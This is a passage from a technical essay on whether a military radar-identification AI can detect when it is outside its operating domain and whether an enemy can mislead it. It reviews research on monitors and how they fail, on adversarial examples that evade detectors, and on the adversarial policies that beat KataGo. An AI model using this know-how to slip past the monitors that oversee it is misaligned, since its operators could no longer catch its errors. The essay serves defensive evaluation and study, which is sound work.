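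A graded display can flicker if the chance of error hovers around a threshold. Singletary and colleagues saw something similar when their aircraft bobbed up and down as the pilot pushed against the altitude limit. ASTM tells designers to prevent rapid switching. A simple remedy is to use two thresholds, so that the assistant stops naming the radar when the chance of error rises above 5 per cent and resumes only when it drops below 3 per cent.

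The strongest reply is to keep a fallback that the crew still uses. The assistant's silence does little harm only if the pilot can still identify most radars from the threat library, the warning receiver and the mission briefing. ASTM allows a human to be the fallback but requires the fallback to be available when selected, and a pilot who hasn't worked without the assistant for a year hardly meets that requirement. Squadrons would have to fly some exercises with the assistant off, and others in which it drops out without notice. Experience with Auto GCAS gives some support to relying on familiar routines. Its roll and pull-up matched what pilots already learned in training, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this led to strongly positive views of the system.

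Practice does not help if the fallback fails for the same reason as the assistant. A hidden radar mode is missing from both the threat library and the training data, so an enemy could defeat the fallback and the assistant with one signal. *Synergistic Simplex* explains that duplicate systems in general remain vulnerable to shared faults, and that using different algorithms or sensors reduces those faults. A useful fallback for the radar assistant would use information other than the pulses, such as the transmitter's position, a camera image or a report from another aircraft. The air force would have to pay for those sources and keep them current, even in years when the assistant seemed to make them unnecessary.

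## Can the aircraft detect that it has left the domain?

A fallback is useful only if the aircraft switches to it in time, so something has to detect that the AI has left its domain. EASA's objective EXP-05 includes two checks. Checking the ranges is simple, but checking the distribution requires a statistical detector, and the detectors researchers have tested miss some new inputs and raise false alarms on many familiar ones.

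Most of the results come from civil cameras and collections of photographs, and they may not carry over to radar. A photograph contains hundreds of thousands of pixels, while the invented radar assistant works from six measurements, and a distance computed from six numbers is easier to interpret. But an enemy can design signals to look normal, whereas the fog in a photograph is not designed to deceive. The image results are good evidence of how these methods fail, but not of how often they would fail on an enemy's signals.

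### Range checks in flight

In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (2025), Torens, Jünger and colleagues tested range checks at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). A small six-rotor drone stood in for an air taxi that must avoid landing on people. A neural network searched images from the drone's downward-facing camera for mannequins representing people. The ODD allowed heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical.

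In October 2022 the team made twelve flights, some deliberately outside these limits, at 10 or 80 metres, at 15 metres per second or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees. They recorded 6,993 images, picked 587 at random and labelled them by hand. Across all 587, 74 per cent of the network's detections were real (a precision of 0.74), and it found about half of the mannequins (a recall of 0.51). When the team dropped the images from outside the ODD, precision rose to 0.96 and recall to 0.87.

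This is good evidence that stated ranges can matter a great deal, although the network missed 13 per cent of the mannequins even inside the ODD. The test conditions were also favourable, because the violations were large and the drone measured its height, speed and angle without using the camera. The radar assistant's monitor, by contrast, gets the pulse interval from the same receiver as the model, so a receiver error would give both the wrong value.

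For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy (a measure of how varied the grey levels are) hardly changed, but the amount of edges completely separated the blurred images from the clear ones. No blurred image scored above 0.01 for edges, and no clear image scored below 0.1.

A monitor with only the first three properties would have had little chance of detecting the tape. The radar assistant has the same weakness with stepped pulse intervals. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) calls for methods that can distinguish a system outside its operating envelope from one with a wrongly modelled envelope. According to the paper, neither out-of-distribution detection nor runtime monitoring was designed to find a wrong model.

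### Distance from the training data

A signal can pass all six range checks and still be a combination that never occurs in the training data. One way to catch it is to measure how far it lies from the training signals. The Mahalanobis distance does this while allowing for parameters that vary together:

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

Here *x* is the list of measurements, μ is the average of the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each parameter varies and how strongly each pair is linked. With only two parameters the formula is simple enough to work by hand. Let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be the two values in standard deviations from the average, and let ρ be their correlation. Then

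d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

The signal at 9.4 GHz with pulses 900 microseconds apart has a frequency 0.8 standard deviations above the average in the invented training data, and its interval, on a logarithmic scale, is 1.2 above. Neither value is unusual alone, but the combination is, because high frequencies nearly always come with short intervals in that data (the correlation is −0.9). The formula gives d² = (0.64 + 1.73 + 1.44) / 0.19 ≈ 20, so the distance is about 4.5. A signal at the same frequency with pulses 70 microseconds apart has an interval 1.2 standard deviations *below* the average, and its distance is only 1.4.

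If the data followed a bell curve, 1 per cent of the training signals would lie beyond a distance of 3.0. A threshold there would reject the odd signal and accept the ordinary one. Torens and colleagues describe the same method for their four image properties but give no detection rate. They point out that a stricter threshold improves the network's results on the remaining images but leaves the crew without its help more often.

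Radar signals don't form one bell curve, because each type of radar has its own cluster. The usual remedy is to calculate a new signal's distance to each known class and keep the smallest. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives this version of the formula. Deep learning methods usually calculate the distance using *features*, the numbers a network computes just before it chooses an answer, rather than the raw measurements.

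A classifier can fail to detect unfamiliar inputs because training gives it only the features that separate the known classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. AUROC is the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a stranger score than a random familiar one. The training classes didn't require a feature that separates cats from dogs, so the network's features for dogs overlapped with those for cats.

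They also found that the detector improved by more than 10 percentage points on average when it used only the features most relevant to one kind of new image. But the best features for one kind made it worse on others, and a developer can't choose them without examples of the new images the detector will face. This is a reason for a cockpit AI to measure distance on the raw pulse measurements as well as on the features. A model that tells radars A and B apart by frequency alone may discard the pulse pattern, and then no detector built on its features can recover it.

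### Scores from the model's outputs

A cheaper method uses the probabilities that the classifier already produces. The network computes a raw score for each radar on its list and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ exp(s_j).

The monitor raises an alarm if the largest probability is too low. The model might give a radar of a type missing from the list raw scores of 6, 2 and 1 for radars A, B and C. The probability for radar A is then 403 / (403 + 7.4 + 2.7), or about 98 per cent, so there is no alarm. A familiar signal in a region where radars A and B overlap might get scores of 3, 2.8 and 0. Its largest probability is 54 per cent, which sets off the alarm. The largest probability measures how easily the model can choose among the known radars, not whether the signal is new.

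Li and colleagues found this failure when they tested 14 image models. With the threshold set so that each model accepted 95 per cent of familiar images, the models accepted on average more than 60 per cent of new ones. The problem is not limited to images, since a language model that classifies how pairs of sentences relate accepted over 92 per cent of unfamiliar text. *CORE* (2026) calls this a "fundamental blind spot" of the whole family of output scores, because they cannot catch a new input on which the model is confident.

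*Conditional-Hierarchical Open-Set Deep Learning for Robust Radio Signals Intelligence* (Al-Jarrah and Alsusa, 2026) combines the two kinds of score for radio signals, with one detector fitted to the network's features and another to its outputs. Li and colleagues tried adding the two scores together on images, which helped with some models and some kinds of new image but had no consistent advantage. If the features don't distinguish the new input from the old ones, the outputs can't either, because the network calculates them from the features.

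### Disagreement between several models

A developer can also train several models on the same data, each from a different random start. Where training signals are plentiful, the models should agree. Where there are none, each has extended its boundaries in its own way, and they may not. The usual measure of disagreement is

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction),

where H(*p*) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p* is the entropy, or uncertainty, of a prediction.

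Suppose one model gives 95 per cent to radar A and 5 per cent to radar C, and another gives the reverse. Their average is 50:50, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each prediction has an entropy of 0.29 bits. The disagreement is the difference, 0.71 bits. If both models had given 50:50, the average would be the same but the disagreement would be zero. Measuring disagreement therefore avoids the false alarm that a plain output score would raise on the familiar overlap between radars A and B.

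However, Li and colleagues point out that the models converge as training data grows, so they also come to agree about inputs unlike any in that data. In a test with three classes of image, using an approximation to a range of possible models, detection of such inputs got worse as the training set grew. Five models trained on an air force's years of peacetime recordings may therefore agree about a radar that belongs to none of the classes they were trained on.

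### Recognising an unknown radar

The methods so far extend an ordinary classifier. Open-set recognition adds "unknown" to the answers it can give. Charlish and Apfeld (2021), in *Recognition of Unknown Radar Emitters With Machine Learning*, compared six open-set approaches. Scholl (2025), in *Identification of Radar Signals from the Spectrogram with Open-Set Deep Learning*, trained a network at Germany's Fraunhofer institute for radar to identify 50 emitters with 97 per cent accuracy, and investigated two techniques for detecting emitters missing from the training data.

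Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Global Attention and Inter-Class Multi-constraint Enforced Open-Set Radar Emitter Individual Identification*, measure how well a network recognises known radars and rejects unknown ones. They train it to pack each known radar's signals into a tight cluster, which leaves space between clusters for signals from unknown radars, and they give each cluster its own rejection threshold. When every test signal came from a known radar and the network could not reject any, it identified 97.55 per cent correctly. With rejection switched on, it recognised 91.78 per cent of known signals and rejected 87.64 per cent of unknown ones. Rejection therefore lowered accuracy on known signals by nearly six points, and about one unknown signal in eight still passed as a known radar. The data came from only three radars, each with four frequencies and two pulse widths, which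 is far less variety than a crowded battlefield would present.

That experiment tested recognition of individual transmitters, not types. Such work looks for the small hardware imperfections that make two copies of the same radar differ, so it bears directly on the truck that imitates radar A. *IriSig-Spoof* (2026), probably the closest test of that case, trained a system on signals from real satellites and then sent it imitations from a ground transmitter absent from the training data, outdoors at 25 and 50 metres. The best detector reached an AUROC of 0.97 and rejected 86 per cent of the imitations. A different scoring method was better at telling the genuine satellites apart, so a developer would have to decide which task matters more.

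Distance is likely to make hardware fingerprints unreliable for a fighter. White, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *BladeSEI*, recorded radar pulses from 12 software-defined radios and trained networks to tell them apart. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 25 dB, the best network scored above 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. At 0 dB, the networks did little better than chance. This was an easy version of the task, because all 12 transmitters were known and the training and test pulses came from the same recording session. If radar A arrives at 25 dB from 40 km away, it arrives at 5 dB from 400 km, the edge of the assistant's domain, where its fingerprint may already be hard to recognise.

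Each receiver also alters the signal in its own way. According to *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026), most researchers have evaluated rejection on a single receiver or under mild changes, and thresholds may become unreliable on a new receiver. Because every aircraft in a squadron has its own receiver, engineers might have to calibrate the detector for each aircraft, and again after a repair.

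They would also have to set the threshold without any examples of the unknown. *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting* (2026), from the aerospace company RTX, addresses this problem. It notes that results in earlier work depended heavily on which transmitters the researchers chose to treat as unknown. Simulated hidden modes could serve as stand-ins, but an experiment by Li and colleagues suggests they may not be enough. They trained an image classifier with an "anything else" class made up of cups and skyscrapers. It then recognised bottles and cans as something else, but not hamsters and mice, which were closer to the porcupines among its known classes. By analogy, a detector trained on simulated stepped intervals should be good at rejecting other stepped intervals, but may not be good at rejecting anything else.

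All of this assumes that the receiver has sorted the pulses correctly before the assistant gets them. *Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings* (2026) studies this sorting when the number and identity of the radars are unknown, and its best method reached an F1 of 0.58 on the full test set. If the receiver mistakenly merges the pulses of two ordinary radars into one stream, the assistant gets a pattern of intervals that neither radar uses. A good detector will correctly flag this input as unfamiliar, even though the enemy has done nothing new.

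### Changes over a sequence of signals

To detect a change in the mix of signals, such as a rise in the share of faint ones from one in ten to seven in ten, the monitor has to keep a running score. A common choice is the cumulative sum,

S_new = max(0, S_old + x − 0.4),

where *x* is 1 for a faint signal and 0 for any other. The constant 0.4 lies halfway between the usual share of faint signals and the share the developer wants to detect. In normal conditions the score falls by 0.3 per signal on average and stays near zero. After the change it rises by 0.3, so it reaches an alarm threshold of 3 after roughly ten signals.

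Five faint signals in a row would trigger an alarm. In practice signals are not independent, since one distant radar may send fifty faint ones in succession, so false alarms would be more common than the one in 100,000 chance calculated for independent signals in normal conditions. It would be more sensible to count radars instead of signals, but the monitor would then take longer to determine whether the aircraft has left the domain.

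Sequences can also expose a fault in a single identification. If the assistant identifies signals from the same direction as radar A, then C, then A again within a few seconds, it is probably unreliable on those signals, whatever its confidence. If the order of the pulses is available, a monitor could also compare each interval with the one before, which would reveal the radar that steps among three values.

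There is little evidence for such tests in the cockpit. The display proposed for DLR's air taxi would show how many images fell outside the ODD in the last 30 seconds, so that the pilot can judge whether the problem is persisting, but the team's published results treat each image separately. The tests also need time, and a missile battery that transmits only briefly before it fires may not provide ten signals.

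### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Even a perfect detector of new signals would miss many of the model's errors. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between inputs that differ from the training data, which are out of distribution, and inputs that the model gets wrong, which are out of the model's scope. A crew needs to know when the model is wrong, and it can be right or wrong whether or not the input resembles its training data.

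| | The assistant is right | The assistant is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar signal | Radar A in its usual mode | A signal from the assistant's weak spot |
| Unfamiliar signal | Radar A at 900 µs, still displayed as "radar A" | A radar that is missing from the list |

Guérin and colleagues measured the gap on photographs. They combined 27 sets of altered or unrelated images with two networks and simulated a perfect detector by using the known labels for which images were new. In most of the 18 tests with new kinds of object, this detector still missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed more when the new images were distorted or tampered-with versions of familiar ones.

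A detector can also reject correct answers. When the researchers doubled the brightness of test photographs, one network's accuracy fell from 94 to 80 per cent. A detector that rejected every brightened photograph would reject four correct answers for each wrong one.

For the radar assistant the gap could be much wider. If 20 of 1,000 signals come from radars that are not on its list, it gets all 20 wrong. At its usual error rate of 3.8 per cent, it also gets 37 of the 980 familiar signals wrong. A perfect novelty detector would catch 20 of those 57 errors, or 35 per cent. To catch the rest, the developer needs a monitor fitted to the model's mistakes. Guérin and colleagues took a small step in that direction by fitting the monitor only on training examples the model gets right. With one type of monitor, this raised the share of errors caught from 75 to 77 per cent without making its alarms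 noticeably less accurate.

### Three monitors on a runway detector

Monitors for ranges, unfamiliar inputs and model errors should complement each other. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested this on a network that finds the runway in images taken during a landing approach. The first monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the ODD. The second used the four image properties from DLR and rejected extreme values. The third checked the network's last layer and rejected outputs unlike those that accompanied correct detections in training. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which appeared in training.

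| Monitors in use | Wrong results rejected | Wrong results accepted | Right results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| ODD ranges | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Input distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| The network's last layer | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

All figures are shares of the whole test set. Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors. They complemented each other, since their combined gain is not far below the sum of their three separate gains.

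The three monitors rejected a very large share of the images, 40.8 per cent, for a small improvement in accuracy. Undetected errors fell from 20.2 to 10.5 per cent of all images, but they still made up 17.7 per cent of the results a crew would actually receive. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have removed errors equal to 8.2 per cent of all images, compared with 9.7 per cent for the monitors. The monitor on the last layer offered the best trade-off, with an error rate of 18.1 per cent after rejecting only about one image in ten. Dario and colleagues conclude that such losses of availability are still too great for safety-critical use.

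The ODD monitor helped far less here than in the DLR flights. A likely reason is that the DLR team chose conditions in which people are hard to recognise, such as a height of 80 metres, whereas a runway may look much the same from outside the permitted approach path. A range check improves results only if the model performs worse outside the range.

A second experiment added blur, fog, noise and extra brightness to the images. Under the lightest noise, the input monitor rejected every image the network got wrong, but it also rejected nearly all of the 68 per cent it got right. With a medium frosted blur, the network was wrong on 38.6 per cent of images, and the input monitor caught these errors on only 6 per cent of all images. This monitor responded to changes in the four properties it measured, whether or not they affected the network. The monitor on the last layer performed poorly at every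 noise level. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6 per cent of images, and the last-layer monitor caught these errors on 4.7 per cent of all images.

### Why no detector works for everything new

Some of these failures will shrink as researchers find better features and thresholds. Others will not, because there is a mathematical limit to what a detector can learn from familiar examples alone. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without assumptions about the new inputs, no algorithm trained only on familiar examples is guaranteed to approach the best possible detector, however many examples it is given.

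The truck that imitates radar A illustrates the first half of the proof. Let α be the share of trucks among all signals with these pulses. A detector that accepts such signals is wrong in a share α of cases, and one that rejects them is wrong in a share 1 − α. Accepting is therefore better only if α is below one half. But the training data contains no trucks, so it provides no information about α, and more recordings of radar A would not help.

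Fang and colleagues proved that detection can be unlearnable even when new signals never coincide with familiar ones. The assistant's domain has a million boxes, of which at least 800,000 contain no training signal. The known radars may use many of these empty boxes occasionally, and the recording flights happened to miss them, or only the enemy's hidden modes may use them. Both possibilities fit the recordings equally well, so any algorithm will produce the same detector for both, and in one of the two cases that detector will be wrong about those boxes.

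Detection is still possible under the theorem, but each detector relies on an assumption about what new inputs are like and works as far as that assumption holds. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) identifies one sufficient assumption, that every new input lies at least some fixed distance from all the familiar ones. An algorithm can then learn to detect new inputs. If the familiar inputs also occupy a region of limited size, as signals within the ODD's ranges do, the developer can work out in advance how much data is enough.

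In radar terms, the developer would have to claim that any hidden mode differs from every known mode by at least, say, 50 microseconds in pulse interval or a comparable amount in some other measurement. This may be reasonable for a radar built to do a new job, but an enemy is free to choose the interval, so the safety case should record the claim as an assumption about enemy behaviour.

### How often an alarm is right

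A detector with impressive test scores can still produce mostly false alarms, because new signals are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 signals are new, and that the detector catches 95 per cent of them and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the rest. It then gives 19 true alarms and 49 false ones, so only 28 per cent of its alarms are right. In general, if π is the share of new signals, *c* the share of them that the detector catches and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

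πc / [πc + (1 − π)f].

| New signals | Caught | False alarm rate | Alarms per 1,000 signals | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 5% | 68 | 28% |
| 2% | 99% | 5% | 69 | 29% |
| 2% | 95% | 1% | 29 | 66% |
| 20% | 95% | 5% | 230 | 83% |

Catching more of the new signals barely changes the result, but cutting false alarms changes it a lot. The radar detector of Xu and colleagues would do worse than the first row. If every known signal it failed to recognise caused a false alarm, it would give about 81 false alarms and 18 true ones, so about 18 per cent of its alarms would be right. The figure may be higher, because the detector may have mistaken some known radars for other known ones.

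The last row of the table might describe the first day of a war, when many hidden modes appear at once. The detector is the same, but most of its alarms are now right. A pilot who has learned over years of exercises that seven alarms in ten are false would be wrongly inclined to dismiss them.

Waiting for a second alarm from the same radar would make a correct warning more likely. If the two alarms were independent, the false alarm rate would fall to 0.25 per cent, the detector would still catch 90 per cent of the new radars, and 88 per cent of its confirmed alarms would be right. But the alarms are unlikely to be independent, because a harmless radar near the edge of the training data will look strange on every sweep, and repeating the test will only confirm the mistake. A second look from another angle or with another sensor would be more useful, if the pilot has time for one.

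## Can an enemy mislead the AI without being detected?

Most detection rates so far were measured on inputs that nobody designed to get past the detector. An enemy can adjust a signal until the model gets it wrong and the detector still accepts it. It can also stay inside the domain by imitating a known radar or by using ordinary equipment in a way the model handles badly. Researchers have studied both methods, but mostly on photographs and board games.

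### Signals adjusted to pass the detector

An adversarial example is the slightly altered input used in an evasion attack. Classifiers that withstand such alterations are hard to build, so many researchers have tried to detect the altered inputs instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) got past all ten detection methods they examined. Many failed even when the attacker knew nothing about the defence.

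Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting altered signals can't be much easier than classifying them correctly. A detector is robust at distance ε if it classifies the original signal correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either classifies it correctly or rejects it. Any such detector can be used to construct a classifier that never rejects a signal and correctly classifies every version within ε/2.

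Suppose the enemy can change only the pulse interval. Radar A uses 100 microseconds, and the detector is robust to changes of up to 40 microseconds, meaning it never accepts a wrong name within that range. A signal arrives with an interval of 118 microseconds, and the detector rejects it. The constructed classifier then searches for any interval within 20 microseconds of 118 that the detector accepts, and copies the name the detector gives there. At least one exists, because 100 is in that window. Any interval it finds is at most 38 microseconds from 100, so the classifier correctly displays "radar A".

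Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε, although the detector may reject more unaltered signals. Being able to reject signals therefore lets the defender withstand alterations up to twice as large. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The theorem's classifier has to search a whole neighbourhood for every input, which might be feasible for six radar measurements but is intractable for a neural network that works on images. The proof also requires a true measure of distance, so it doesn't apply to attacks that cover a patch of an image. It concerns altered versions of familiar signals, so it doesn't apply to an entirely new type of radar either.

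The theorem's main use is to check whether a detector's reported performance is plausible. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors and found that 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any then known. One detector for small photographs had a reported accuracy of 75 per cent against alterations of size 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75 per cent accuracy at size 1.45, where the best one at the time managed 30 per cent. This is probably because most of the developers had tested only fixed attacks. Many of the detectors failed completely in later tests by informed attackers, who know the detector and design the input to beat it. Figures backed by mathematical proof agree with the theorem. One detector had a proven accuracy of 37 per cent, and a classifier had 39 per cent at half the alteration size.

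The evidence from radar is more limited. Xu and colleagues tested their network on unknown radars that nobody had adjusted to resemble the known ones. Xing and colleagues studied deliberate attacks, but their attacker had no access to the model's internals. Neither experiment shows how a detector would perform against an enemy with a copy of it.

Such an enemy would still have less control over the model's input than someone altering an image file, who can set every pixel exactly. A radar crew controls what it transmits, but reflections, noise and the aircraft's own receiver all change the signal before it reaches the model. A very small, precise alteration may not survive these changes, especially at long range.

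The US National Academies wrote in 2023 that AI models "cannot robustly detect" data from outside their training distribution. A European Defence Agency working group concluded in 2025 that no known defence works against every kind of attack, and recommended combining several defences.

### Legal moves that defeat a Go program

An enemy may not need to alter anything to mislead the AI. The best-documented example comes from Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far better than any human, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

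The adversary, a second program, trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could give KataGo's neural network any position and read the output, but had no access to the network's internal parameters. It first played early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win. During games it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, and won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo used no search. After the researchers blocked this trick with a simple rule, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a new adversary against the protected program, using about 14 per cent of the computing that had gone into KataGo. The new adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs, but it exploited a different weakness by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing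 the ring.

KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of a game it went on to lose, often until one move before the capture. A monitor that relied on the program's confidence would have raised no alarm. Wang and colleagues found a few channels deep in the network that responded very differently when they broke the ring by changing a single stone. A monitor could perhaps watch those channels, but its designer would have to know about the attack first.

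KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from ring positions. The old adversary then won none of 50 games against one of the newly trained networks. After further training, the adversary won 47 per cent of 400 games against the same network, with KataGo searching more deeply than before. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences, each against adversaries trained to beat it. The table gives results from both studies.

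| Go program | Positions searched per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more such positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A new program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

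The 91 per cent came from a new trick in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. The other attacks all used variants of the ring. These variants look much alike to a human, but a program that had learned to stop one often failed against the next.

The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a newly trained adversary won 81 per cent of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing. Finding the attacks to train against is harder, and took 18 times as much computing in their experiment as the defence did. They suggest generating a much wider variety of attacks, or letting the program update itself while an opponent is still learning to beat it. The newest KataGo network they tested dates from May 2024, so their results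 don't show whether later versions still have the weakness.

### How far Go resembles air combat

The most important difference is that the adversary could practice against KataGo as often as it liked, and KataGo never changed, while an enemy radar crew sees only how passing aircraft react. In the invented example, one signal in 200 falls in the radar assistant's weak spot. If a crew picked settings at random, with the same 1 in 200 chance of hitting the weak spot, and watched 20 aircraft react to each setting, it would need about 4,000 aircraft approaches on average to find it. But an enemy with a copy of the model could practice against it much as the Go researchers did against KataGo.

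Limited access is only partial protection, though, because an attack developed against one model can work against another. Without retraining, the ring adversary won 6.1 per cent of games against a second program, Leela Zero, and 3.5 per cent against a third, ELF OpenGo. People can also learn the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. An air force that found a weakness in one stolen model could similarly teach its crews to exploit it.

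KataGo makes its own moves, so an opponent can steer it into trouble over dozens of turns. An AI that manoeuvres the aircraft, as Centaur did on the Gripen E, could be steered in the same way. The radar assistant only names signals, so an enemy has fewer ways to mislead it. Its pilot may also notice something odd, much as a human Go player can easily learn to avoid the ring.

In other respects, Go should have been easy for the defender. The board is fully visible, the rules permit only a limited number of moves, and KataGo had practised against a strong opponent throughout its training. No air force can give a cockpit AI comparable practice against a real enemy. The Go results are therefore strong evidence that an AI can perform very well on average and still have serious weaknesses, but much weaker evidence about how quickly an enemy would find one in the air.

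### What a model can guarantee if it may abstain

Some guarantees hold even against an enemy who knows everything about the model. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved one that holds however unusual the enemy's inputs are. The model must be able to abstain, and it must receive a whole batch of new, unlabeled inputs before choosing which to answer.

Suppose the assistant only has to decide whether a signal comes from a missile radar. The developer trains it on *n* labelled signals. The enemy then takes a batch of *n* new signals and replaces as many as it likes, with full knowledge of the training data, the trained model and the method.

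The method searches for a rival rule of the same general form that agrees with the model on every training signal but disagrees with it on many signals in the batch. It rejects every signal on which the two disagree. It repeats these steps until the remaining signals on which any rival disagrees with the model make up at most a small share of the original batch.

This works because the true rule is one of the possible rivals. If the model were wrong about many of the remaining signals, the true rule would differ from it on them, and the method would not have stopped. The method rejects few genuine signals because it never rejects a training signal, and new genuine signals come from the same distribution as the training ones.

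With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the batch that the model gets wrong is at most

ε* = √((2d/n) × log₂ 2n) + (1/n) × log₂(1/δ),

and so is the share of genuine signals that it rejects. Here *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the rules are. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For rules that draw one flat boundary through six measurements, *d* is 7. With 200,000 training signals, a batch of the same size and δ at 1 per cent, ε* is about 3.6 per cent.

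Checking signals as a batch defeats an enemy who has found a weak spot and uses it every time, because thousands of nearly identical signals form a suspicious cluster even though each may look ordinary. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this on handwritten letters. Their simulated adversary found one misclassified example of each of eight letters and repeated it 3,000 times with invisible changes, so that these copies made up half the test set. A leading method that decides when to abstain from the training data alone had an error rate of 77 per cent. A simple version of the batch method made few errors and rejected few normal letters.

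The assistant may abstain on many signals, because the theorem limits only the rejection of genuine ones. If the enemy replaces 70 per cent of the batch, the assistant may reject all of the replaced signals and a further 3.6 per cent. The developer can require fewer errors, but this raises the limit on false rejections, to about 13 per cent if errors are held to 1 per cent.

At ten signals per second, one aircraft would also need more than five hours to collect a batch of 200,000. The method therefore suits ground staff who examine a squadron's recordings between flights better than a pilot who needs an answer immediately. The guarantee weakens as models become more flexible. If *d* were 10,000, which is plausible for a neural network, ε* would exceed 100 per cent and the method would guarantee nothing.

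The theorem also assumes that some rule of the chosen form is always right. If the best such rule is wrong on 3.8 per cent of signals, no method can guarantee that errors and false rejections both stay below √(0.038/8), or 6.9 per cent. Later researchers have made the approach more practical for simple models. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives the first complete algorithms that handle flat boundaries and stay efficient as the number of measurements grows. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies abstention to models that learn to act by imitation.

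### Signals that arrive one at a time

A pilot can't wait for a batch of inputs, so results on inputs that arrive one at a time are more relevant to the cockpit. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) consider a stream of *T* inputs into which an adversary may insert any number of its own. The model answers or abstains on each input, then learns the right answer. Every wrong answer counts as an error, but an abstention counts only if the input was genuine.

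Much depends on whether the model knows the distribution of genuine inputs. If it does, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, guarantee at most

d × ln(1 + T) / ln(4/3)

wrong answers, and on average no more than two false abstentions. For *d* = 7, that is 224 wrong answers in 10,000 signals and 336 in a million, however many of the signals come from the enemy.

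If the distribution is unknown, errors grow much faster. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proves that a total error of order √T over T signals is unavoidable, even for some of the simplest families of rules. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee for rules of any finite VC dimension d. Blanchard and colleagues improved that guarantee to about √(dT) wrong answers and as many false abstentions, which is the best possible balance. A hundred times as many signals therefore means about ten times as many errors, compared with one and a half times as many when the distribution is known.

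An air force's peacetime recordings give it some knowledge of genuine signals. But Edelman and Goel point out that the known-distribution method of Goel and colleagues needs exact answers to questions about the distribution, and that estimating those answers would take an enormous number of recordings. Genuine signals also change when a war begins.

The √(dT) result also holds only if the adversary chooses all its inputs in advance. An enemy who watches the aircraft and adapts is harder to resist. For flat boundaries, Blanchard and colleagues still have a guarantee, but it includes a term that grows with the fifth power of both the number of measurements and log *T*. For six measurements and 10,000 signals, that term is about 500 million before constants, so the guarantee offers no protection at this scale.

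Every version of the theory also assumes that the assistant learns the right answer at least after each input it answers, but a crew may learn what a radar really was only days later, or never. The theory does not penalize abstaining on the enemy's inputs, although in combat an enemy may want to force the assistant into silence. Finally, it assumes perfectly consistent answers. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), a thesis, notes that real data rarely separate so cleanly, and extends the theory to noisy answers only for a very simple case.

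None of these guarantees covers the truck that imitates radar A. They all assume that, apart from some random noise, the same input has the same right answer in training and in use, and the truck's pulses break this assumption. To fix this, the aircraft needs a measurement that differs between the truck and radar A.

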